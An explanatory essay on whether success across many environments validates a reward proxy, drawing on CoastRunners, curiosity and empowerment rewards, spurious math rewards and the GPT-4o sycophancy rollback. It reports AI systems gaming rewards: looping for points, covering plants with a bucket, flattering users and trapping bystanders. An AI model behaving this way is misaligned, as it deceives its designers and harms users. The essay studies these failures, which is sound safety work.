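# How much success across many environments should reassure us about a reward proxy

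## Reward proxies and the environments they are tested in

A reward proxy is a measurable number that designers use to train an AI system in place of the outcome they actually want. Examples include game scores, the number of software tests passed, and ratings from a neural network trained to predict human judgements. Designers mostly come to trust a proxy by training on it in a range of settings and seeing the system behave well. It is much less clear how far that experience carries over to untried settings.

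The standard example of a proxy going wrong comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone can by completing the course normally.

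### How a reward shapes behaviour

Clark and Amodei used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. CoastRunners is one environment, meaning a task setting with its own situations, actions and consequences. At each step the agent observes the situation and takes an action, which changes the situation and earns the agent a number called the reward. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward over the long run. The result is a policy, meaning what the agent does in each situation. The designer's wishes affect training only through the reward. In CoastRunners the true objective was to finish the race, but nothing in the training measured that.

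OpenAI explained that designers use such stand-ins because it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what they want an agent to do. It added that these "imperfect but easily measured proxies" often work well. Convenience probably played a part too. OpenAI was training agents on Universe, a platform that it said opened with over 1,000 environments drawn from games, websites and other applications. Writing a careful reward for each would be a great deal of work, and games already have scores.

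A carefully written reward can also fail. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over. A fuller reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one, but designers can easily leave out such a condition. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the CoastRunners failure to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding steps on the way to a goal. Shaping is useful because a boat that moves at random will hardly ever finish a race, and would learn almost nothing from a reward given only at the finish line. But intermediate rewards can change which policy scores best, as they did in CoastRunners.

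Nine years later, Clark, who had since co-founded the AI company Anthropic, returned to the boat in a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He saw no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a reward that correlates with being helpful in a conversation. His comparison is not a research finding, and rewards for language models depend on far more than a count of targets. But in both cases, designers train on something they can measure and hope that doing so also produces what they want.

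### From past successes to the next environment

The reasoning by which a designer comes to trust a proxy has three steps:

1. Training on the proxy gave good behaviour in each of *n* environments.
2. The next environment resembles those *n*.
3. So training on the proxy will give good behaviour in the next environment.

CoastRunners illustrates the trouble with step 2. (It is a poor test of step 1, since OpenAI gave no results for the other racing games in its benchmark.) The game has the usual features of a racing game, such as a course, opponents, a finish line and points. But where the targets stood and how soon they came back determined whether some behaviour other than racing would score better than racing. Two games can look alike to a person and still differ in whether racing scores best.

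The assumption about the score was still reasonable, since a high score may well go with good racing among people who are trying to win. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this limit in its definition of a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the situations and actions that some base policy visits. The correlation therefore depends on the player's behavior as well as on the game, and training changes that behavior. An agent that has discovered the lagoon no longer plays as the people did, so the correlation may not hold for it.

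One remedy OpenAI suggested would, in effect, have the agent carry out the three steps itself. The agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one, which would presumably favour finishing the race. OpenAI itself noted the risk that an agent trained on many racing games where driving off the road carries little penalty might conclude that it also matters little in a new setting with much higher stakes.

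### Judging success without the proxy

Step 1 is less safe than it looks, because it depends on what "good behaviour" means. The term cannot mean a high proxy score, since policies that do what the designer wants and policies that have found a way around it both score highly.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simplified version of the boat race. A boat moves around a track of squares for 100 moves, gaining 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow and losing 1 point per move. A second number, which the agent never sees, records its net clockwise progress around the track. A boat sailing laps enters an arrow square on every second move and finishes with about 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points. A boat that repeatedly steps off one arrow square and back onto it scores about the same, so only the hidden number distinguishes the two.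 Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on this task, and both learned to go back and forth instead of completing laps.

Researchers now build the same separation into experiments on language models. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to turn six digits into a twelve-digit answer using a table of rules, but the program that assigns the reward checks only the last two digits. Wrong answers with the right ending therefore earn the same reward as correct answers, and a separate label records whether the whole answer is correct. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. On questions with a hint, the proxy rewards the hinted answer, while the true reward goes to the correct one. On questions without a hint, the two rewards are identical by construction, so testing only on those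 questions could never reveal that the proxy is flawed.

Leike and colleagues note that in real applications the true objective exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants. Without a hidden score to consult, people have to judge success by watching the system, reviewing samples of its work or running checks that played no part in training. These checks can also be wrong. Even *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* uses language models to judge parts of the "true" reward. A second measure is useful because its errors are likely to differ from the proxy's, but not if both miss the same problems.

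### Reward hacking, regret and failure rate

We can define the remaining terms with an invented example. A designer wants a boat to complete as many laps as it can in ten minutes, but trains it with a reward for each target it hits. The boat can either race or circle. On course A, targets reappear only after the boat crosses the finish line, while on course B they reappear within seconds.

| Course | Policy | Targets hit (proxy) | Laps (true objective) |
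|---|---|---|---|
| A | Race | 48 | 4 |
| A | Circle | 3 | 0 |
| B | Race | 48 | 4 |
| B | Circle | 60 | 0 |

Maximising the proxy produces racing on A and circling on B. The switch to circling on B is reward hacking: it raises the proxy by 12 targets and costs 4 laps. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the formal version. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

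$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If racing and circling are the only policies available, the proxy and the objective are a hackable pair on B but not on A, although neither has changed. Skalse and colleagues also proved that when the set includes every policy, including those that choose partly at random, any two rewards are hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies the same way. Hackability is therefore too common to be much of a warning. It means that some switch between policies would raise the proxy and lower the objective, but it doesn't show that training will find that switch or how far the objective would fall.

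Regret is how far the boat's policy falls short, on the true objective, of the best policy available in that environment. It is 0 laps on A and 4 on B. On a course C, where some targets lie a little off the racing line, the boat might swerve to collect them and complete 3 laps instead of 4, a regret of 1.

Regret measures distance from the best achievable result, so it cannot distinguish a system that is merely less useful than it could be from one that does damage. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to fix this with two reference points. The first is the baseline value, which is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. A boat left in the dock completes no laps, and neither does the circling boat, so measured in laps the circling boat is exactly at the baseline, useless but harmless. If the designer also cares about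 the boats it rams, it falls below the baseline and counts as detrimental. The second reference point, used to grade how bad such a result is, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. In their scheme, a system approaches catastrophe as it undoes the benefits that separate the baseline from that lower point.

The failure rate is the share of environments in a stated population in which optimising the proxy gives behaviour that is bad by the true objective. Suppose the game has 200 courses, the designer calls anything under 2 laps bad, and maximising targets leads to circling on 10 of the courses. The failure rate is then 5 percent, and a random suite of 20 courses would miss all 10 bad ones about one time in three. The rate depends on both the threshold for bad behaviour and the population of courses. If the designer demands 4 laps, every course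 like C also counts as a failure. If players start designing their own courses, the population changes and the 5 percent no longer applies.

### A wrong reward, a wrong goal or a lack of skill

The failure rate covers environments where maximising the proxy is itself a mistake. A system can also behave badly where the proxy is sound, because designers often train a policy in one set of environments and then use it in others without further training.

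Suppose the designer corrects the reward so that the boat earns points only for crossing the finish line, but on every training course the finish is beside a lighthouse. If the boat learns to head for the lighthouse, it will steer skilfully to the wrong place on a new course where the lighthouse is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced it in a game agent that kept running to the end of each level after they had moved the coin that earned the reward. A boat trained only in calm water may also fail on a new course, but by capsizing in waves it lacks the skill to handle. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish the two kinds of failure by asking whether the system is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, and they class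 the failure as one of capability if it is not.

To someone on the shore, all three boats fail to finish. The proxy score in the new environment is the first clue to why. If the reward is wrong, the score is high, because the agent is getting what it was trained to get. If the reward is right and the boat heads for the lighthouse or capsizes, the score is low, and an observer has to look at the boat's behaviour to see whether it shows any skill.

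Real cases can be hard to classify even when both the visible and hidden rewards are known. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the toy boat race to language models without training them on it or telling them its goal. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell into a loop between two squares, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it acts, sailed laps. Çağatan and Zhao class the loop as reward hacking. But GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 on the visible reward and 12.66 on the hidden one, against 24.07 and 48.42 for the Qwen model. Since the looping boat did worse on the proxy as well, its behavior looks more like a lack of skill, or a failure to work out the task. Their tomato-watering task fits the label better. An agent in that task can put a bucket over its head so that every plant looks watered, and GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the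 visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden one.

Distinguishing these failures matters because they need different remedies. Leike and colleagues point out that training pushes an unskilled agent to improve, because skill earns it more reward, but a faulty reward gives the agent no reason to correct the fault. Greater skill can even do harm when the goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of its environment. Improving that model would probably make the system more competent, but if it had learned a biased sense of what is rewarding, it would pursue the wrong end more competently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the failures can also occur together, since a designer can specify the goal imperfectly and the system can then generalise badly from it. For example, a boat that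 earns points for hitting targets, and is trained on courses that all finish beside a lighthouse, might circle for points on one new course and head for the lighthouse on another, and correcting the points would stop only the circling.

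## Four reward designs that worked widely and then failed

Unlike the CoastRunners reward, the four rewards in this section have published records of success. Each gave good results in a range of tests before someone found a setting where it did badly, and the published accounts are detailed enough to compare that setting with the tests.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent rewarded only at the exit of a maze may never learn to get there. One remedy is a curiosity reward, which the agent earns by reaching situations it failed to predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported the first large test of agents that had no other reward.

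Their reward comes from two neural networks. One, written $\phi$, condenses each screen image $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, called features. The other, $f$, takes the current screen and the agent's action $a$ and predicts the features of the next screen. The reward at step $t$ is the squared error of that prediction:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The predictor keeps training on whatever the agent sees, so a familiar place soon yields little reward. The agent then gets more reward by going somewhere new.

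Burda and colleagues tried this in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which curious agents played both sides, two physics simulations and two mazes. They used the games' own scores only to measure how well the agents did. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

Curious agents outscored random play in 70 percent of the Atari games with one choice of features and in 75 percent with another. Random play is a low bar, but in some games the agents did about as well as agents trained on the score. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The agents playing Pong eventually kept up rallies so long that they broke the software running the game.

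In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, seeking surprise can lead to points because the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict as bricks disappear. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent also learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that, more generally, novelty and score often rise together in games made by people because designers are good at leading players through a game by giving them new things to find. This is a conjecture, and they point to Atlantis and Ice Hockey as exceptions within the suite, where a curious agent can do worse than random play.

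The problem is events that remain unpredictable however much the predictor learns. Suppose a television switches to one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect predictor can only give each channel a probability of one in eight. In a more general version of the reward, the agent earns the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, so every press earns $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, however long the agent keeps pressing. A corridor that always looks the same earns nothing once the predictor has learned it.

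None of the games had caused this problem, so Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze to produce it, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the room, while agents that also received the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but because the agents were still rewarded for reaching the room, some learned to reach it consistently when trained long enough.

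In the plain maze, a large prediction error usually meant that the agent had found somewhere new. In front of the television it meant only that the channel had changed. (The 54 environments include the maze with the television, so the case for curiosity rests on the other 53.)

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, proposed rewarding learning progress instead, meaning how much the predictor has just improved:

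$$r_t = g(x_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current predictor's mean squared error, and $g$ is a second network's estimate of its value before the predictor's latest update. A random picture is as hard to predict after an update as before it, so the difference between $g$ and $\varepsilon_t$ stays close to zero and the television stops producing reward.

They compared seven exploration rewards in MountainCar, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. Three of the seven rewards, averaged over five runs, did as follows:

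| Reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, as in one of the 2018 designs | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

A designer who had seen only the noise-free results would have ranked prediction error second of the seven methods and learning progress fifth. With noise, prediction error came last and learning progress came first, though its lead over disagreement was well within the variation between runs. The pattern was milder in a three-room maze, where another method narrowly covered the most ground without noise and learning progress covered the most with it. Hou and colleagues chose noise that would expose the weakness their reward was meant to remove, so these results provide little evidence about whether it has other weaknesses.

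### Empowerment and the bystander

An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants can try to infer it from what they do, at the risk of guessing wrong. Empowerment avoids the guess. The designer rewards the assistant for widening the range of outcomes that the person can bring about, whatever the person turns out to want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state $s$ as

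$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s),$$

where $A$ is a sequence of the person's actions, $S_T$ is the state in which it ends, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the actions tells you about the result. If every action has a definite effect, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone shut in on all sides can reach one state and has an empowerment of $\log_2 1 = 0$. Moving an obstacle so that they can reach eight raises it to 3 bits.

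Du and colleagues first tested the idea in a small grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. With the person shut in at the centre, the empowerment assistant let them reach their goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that inferred the goal also succeeded every time when it had only two candidate goals and one was right. It succeeded in 55 percent of trials when the short list left out the true goal, and in 50 percent when it treated every square as a candidate. Its typical mistake was to put a block on top of the goal, after which the person stood waiting beside the block and gave the assistant no new clue. The empowerment assistant was slower, averaging 4.8 steps to the goal against 2.6 for goal inference with the correct short list.

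In the second test, twenty people played Lunar Lander, steering a spacecraft onto a landing site with help from a software copilot that could not see where the site was. Adding an empowerment bonus to the copilot's reward for landing raised the success rate from 17 to 33 percent. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so Du and colleagues instead measured how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random simulated flights. They tried weights for the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and settled on 0.001. If the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which kept the lander easy to control but didn't land it.

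Each of these tests had one person in it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added another. In their suite, Disempower-Grid, a user and a bystander each walk towards their own goals on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, and an assistant moves the boxes. They trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither reward took any account of the bystander. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment over an episode with what it would have been alongside an assistant that acted at random, and counted the bystander as disempowered if it was lower. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities:

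| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment reward | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

A rate of 43 or 56 percent may be weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the rates count any loss, however small, and the bystander could show a loss or a gain even if the assistant had no systematic effect. The assistants' behaviour in the worst layouts is stronger evidence. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another that could move any box left a bystander shut in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and letting the bystander out gained nothing.

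Goal inference did worse in every row, though the difference is statistically significant only for the assistants that could move any box. The gap was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to stop them. Their calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random, which may have left less to gain from freezing the bystander. Giving an assistant more abilities had no consistent effect on the rates, so results for one set of abilities would have been a poor guide to results for another.

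In the 2020 grid, empowerment beat goal inference because it didn't depend on a correct list of goals. That advantage has no bearing on the bystander, whose interests appear in neither reward. With one person in the grid the omission costs nothing, and the best test results in the world would not have revealed it. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of the two people's empowerment, on 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander gained in 52 percent of them and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. (Those 106 came from a batch of 110, a much higher rate than any in the table's empowerment column, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on which layouts one draws.)

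### Random rewards for solving mathematics problems

In 2025, training on random rewards improved one language model's score on a standard mathematics test by nearly three quarters as much as training on rewards for correct answers, even though random rewards don't measure mathematical skill.

Researchers often train language models on mathematics with a program that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. In a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with random or wrong ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such reward programs, random rewards raised the accuracy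 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on the 500 problems of MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on MATH-500. One of their faulty rewards favored a wrong answer that the model often gave, and this also improved Qwen's score noticeably. They note that such gains have been reported on several well-known benchmarks, but mostly for Qwen2.5 models. Llama and OLMo2, two other model families, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition held after the model's release.

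There are three main explanations. Shao and colleagues favoured clipping, a safeguard in the training method. A coin flip carries no information about which answers are right, so its upward and downward pushes on the model should cancel out on average. Clipping can upset that balance because it limits how far one update may change the probability of each word or word fragment, typically to 20 percent either way. Wu and colleagues calculate that a word with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which never takes effect because no probability can exceed 1. A word with a probability of 0.5 is limited in both directions, at 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards would then tend to reinforce whatever the model already writes with confidence. Shao and colleagues argued that for Qwen this included a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which presumably helps its accuracy.

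*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found little support for this. In its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of words, and the ordinary part of each update was calculated to be at least about 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. That comparison isn't decisive, because large random changes can cancel out over many updates while a small bias adds up. The better evidence is that accuracy often rose when clipping was switched off.

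Wu and colleagues argue that the explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in its training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the problems from the partial question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent.

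They then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's general strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500. However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in the form of their answers. Many are long decimals, which the model rarely gets exactly right, so the researchers had to replace the usual reward of 1 or 0 with a graded one.

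*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for contamination, from a search for memorised answers inside the network. The researchers took 128 MATH-500 problems that Qwen had answered wrongly before training on faulty rewards and correctly afterwards. A detector flagged 79 of them as probably answered from memory. When they damped 50 neurons in one layer on the flagged problems, the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers. The detector flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems, so the damping did not change accuracy there. Memory therefore seems to account for some of the gain. The other 109 answers survived, perhaps because the model reached them in another way or because the memories extend well beyond those 50 neurons. Yan and colleagues describe the memory shortcut as partly distributed across the network.

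Chen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how well a model already solves the problems. If $n$ answers in a group of 16 are correct, the variance in the credit that coin flips give to the correct ones is $n(16-n)/64$. That is 1 when half the answers are right and 0.44 when 14 are, so a strong model should train more stably. They add that for a strong model, more of the damage comes from correct answers that go unrewarded and less from wrong ones that are rewarded. Their explanation accounts for stability better than for improvement, because the average credit that coin flips give to correct answers is zero for any $n$.

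Some experiments also support Chen and colleagues' explanation. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model further trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, although without clipping its training broke down around step 150. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not improve similarly, despite possible contamination. But Chen and colleagues say that the distilled model's base and teacher models also show contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement does not cleanly separate the two explanations.

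Some of the gain may have nothing to do with mathematics. The program that marks an answer often looks for it in a particular place, such as inside a box command, and training can teach a model to put it there. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen also improved slightly on the newer LiveMathBench. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which they attribute to better formatting. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the effect of formatting in models trained on correct rewards, comparing each model before and after training. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82 percent of the gain that common marking programs reported on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from the answer's format. For one 32-billion-parameter pair, trained by a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

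Gupta and Joshi consider the cause still open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. So far, clipping looks like the weakest explanation, and contamination has the best support for at least part of the gain on MATH-500. More than one explanation could be true. Whatever the cause, a designer who tested only Qwen on well-known benchmarks would have found a worthless reward nearly as good as a correct one. Such a narrow choice of model is common. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

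### A thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o

A commercial release can fail in a similar way after far more varied testing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, and it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main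 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That diagnosis is early. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI didn't say how heavily it weighted each reward signal or report measurements of sycophancy before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

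Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics, coding and general conversation. It also ran safety evaluations and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers who had talked to it felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they complained more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company put the positive results ahead of the testers' impressions and released the model.

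OpenAI watched early use for two days after the full release before concluding that the model was not behaving as intended. On Sunday night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It is harder here than in the other cases to say what differed in the setting where the reward failed, because the A/B test already involved real people using the real product. The full release reached many more of them, and OpenAI says that it had not focused enough on how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where an agreeable answer can do more harm than in a coding question. But some of the same behaviour was very likely present in the A/B test, where nothing would have identified it as a problem. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that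 had gone into the new reward, so a reply that pleased a user by flattering them would have counted in the model's favour in both training and the test.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It would also treat problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if it had only imperfect measurements or testers' impressions to go on, and even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates before release, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and tell users about smaller updates and their known limitations. Most of these promises concern how OpenAI tests a model and decides whether to release it. OpenAI didn't say in its account whether it would keep user feedback as a reward or how it would weight it.

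### What varied and what stayed the same

All four suites had real variety in them, but each held something constant that turned out to matter.

| Reward | What varied in the tests | What stayed the same until the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Games, physics simulations and the layout of levels | The agent had no button that produced endless surprises |
| Empowerment | Positions of the blocks and goals, and the skill of the pilots | The assistant affected only one person |
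| Random rewards | Mathematics benchmarks and kinds of faulty reward | The models came from one family, and the benchmarks were older than the models |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Tasks, topics and users | No release test measured sycophancy |

More tests of the same kind would probably not have helped. A forty-ninth Atari game would have been unlikely to contain anything like the television, and another thousand grids with one person in them could not have shown what happens to a second person. The GPT-4o case is somewhat different, because the gap was in what OpenAI measured, not where it tested the model. Adding users to the A/B test would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the new version.

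The last column of the table is much easier to fill in after a failure than before one, because any suite keeps very many things the same and most of them never matter. Still, in two of the cases people had named the danger before the suite contained a test for it. Burda and colleagues knew about the noisy television as a thought experiment, and OpenAI had discussed sycophancy.

We also can't use these cases to estimate how often a reward that has worked widely goes on to fail, because four failures could come from five widely tested rewards or from five thousand. We know about these cases because the rewards failed or because their success made no sense. Researchers rarely write a paper when a reward that worked in 50 environments also works in the next one, and a company has little reason to publish an account of an update that caused no trouble. Other failures go unreported because nobody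 notices them or because the people responsible keep quiet.

The percentages within these cases don't show how many rewards with a good record will do badly somewhere new, because each is a failure rate for a particular reward in a particular set of environments. Curious agents failed to beat random play in 25 to 30 percent of the Atari games, but those games were all made to entertain people. The Disempower-Grid rates come from small random layouts in a suite that Yang and colleagues designed to bring out harm to bystanders.

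## Why passing every test can leave a proxy's flaws hidden

The curiosity and empowerment suites initially left out the one thing that each reward handled badly. A reward ranks everything a system might do, but a test shows only how it ranks the options available in that test. A good reward and a flawed one may rank all of a suite's options the same way and differ on something the suite never offered. If both would pass, passing gives the designer no reason to think they have written the good one.

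### Lava and the second sensor

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem in a simulated world called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target on a grid quickly while avoiding grass. She writes a reward that works on a training map of 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The robot then has to cross maps that are 5 percent lava, a terrain Alice never considered.

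The reward for a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(\xi)$$

In the simplest version, $\phi_k(\xi)$ is the number of squares of terrain $k$ on the route and $w_k$ is the value of each such square. On a map without lava, $\phi_{\text{lava}}$ is zero for every route, so lava weights of −5, 0 and +5 all produce the same behaviour.

Bayes' rule shows how little such maps can teach. Take two hypotheses about what Alice wants, identical except that lava is worth −5 per square under $H_-$ and +5 under $H_+$. After seeing her choose a reward that leads to behaviour $b$, the odds are

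$$\frac{P(H_- \mid b)}{P(H_+ \mid b)} = \frac{P(b \mid H_-)}{P(b \mid H_+)} \times \frac{P(H_-)}{P(H_+)}.$$

If the map has no lava, both hypotheses give every route the same value, so Alice is equally likely to choose $b$ under either. The first ratio on the right is 1, and after $n$ such maps it is $1^n = 1$. Someone who began at even odds is still at even odds after a million maps. (Someone who suspects that people who dislike grass also dislike lava could learn a little indirectly, but only because of that suspicion.)

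Now we add one map with lava, where the direct route crosses four dirt squares and one lava square, and the detour crosses seven dirt squares. Each dirt square is worth −1. The direct route is worth −9 under $H_-$ and +1 under $H_+$, and the detour is worth −7 under both. If Alice chooses between two candidate rewards, one for each route, with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's true value, she picks the detour with probability 0.88 under $H_-$ and 0.0003 under $H_+$. Picking the detour would shift even odds to about 2,600 to 1 in favor of $H_-$. Picking the direct route would be less informative, because it would suggest only that a lava square is worth more than −3 to her, the value of the detour's three extra dirt squares.

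A feature can also be present on every map and still go untested. In another version of Lavaland, the robot has two sensors, and each reports whether a square is dirt, grass or target. They agree on every training map. If the reward gives weight $a$ to "target" on the first sensor and $b$ to "target" on the second, a target square is worth $a + b$, and the maps provide no information about how to divide that sum. On the test maps, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. With weights of 1 for target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, the possible divisions compare as follows:

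| Square | First sensor | Second sensor | All weight on first | All weight on second | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | Target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dirt | Dirt | Dirt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grass | Grass | Grass | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Lava | Grass | Target | −0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |

The first three rows could repeat over any number of training maps without favouring one of the last three columns over another.

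### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, to be read in the light of the environments she wrote it for. They assume that she is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in those environments:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\,\big]\Big)$$

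Here $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights she wrote, $w^*$ her true weights, $\tilde{M}$ the training map, and $\pi$ the routes she expects the robot to take. $\beta$ measures her skill as a designer. At $\beta = 0$ her choice carries no information, and at high values she almost always picks one of the best rewards. Applying Bayes' rule gives a range of plausible true weights, which is narrow for grass against dirt but, for lava, as wide as before she chose her weights.

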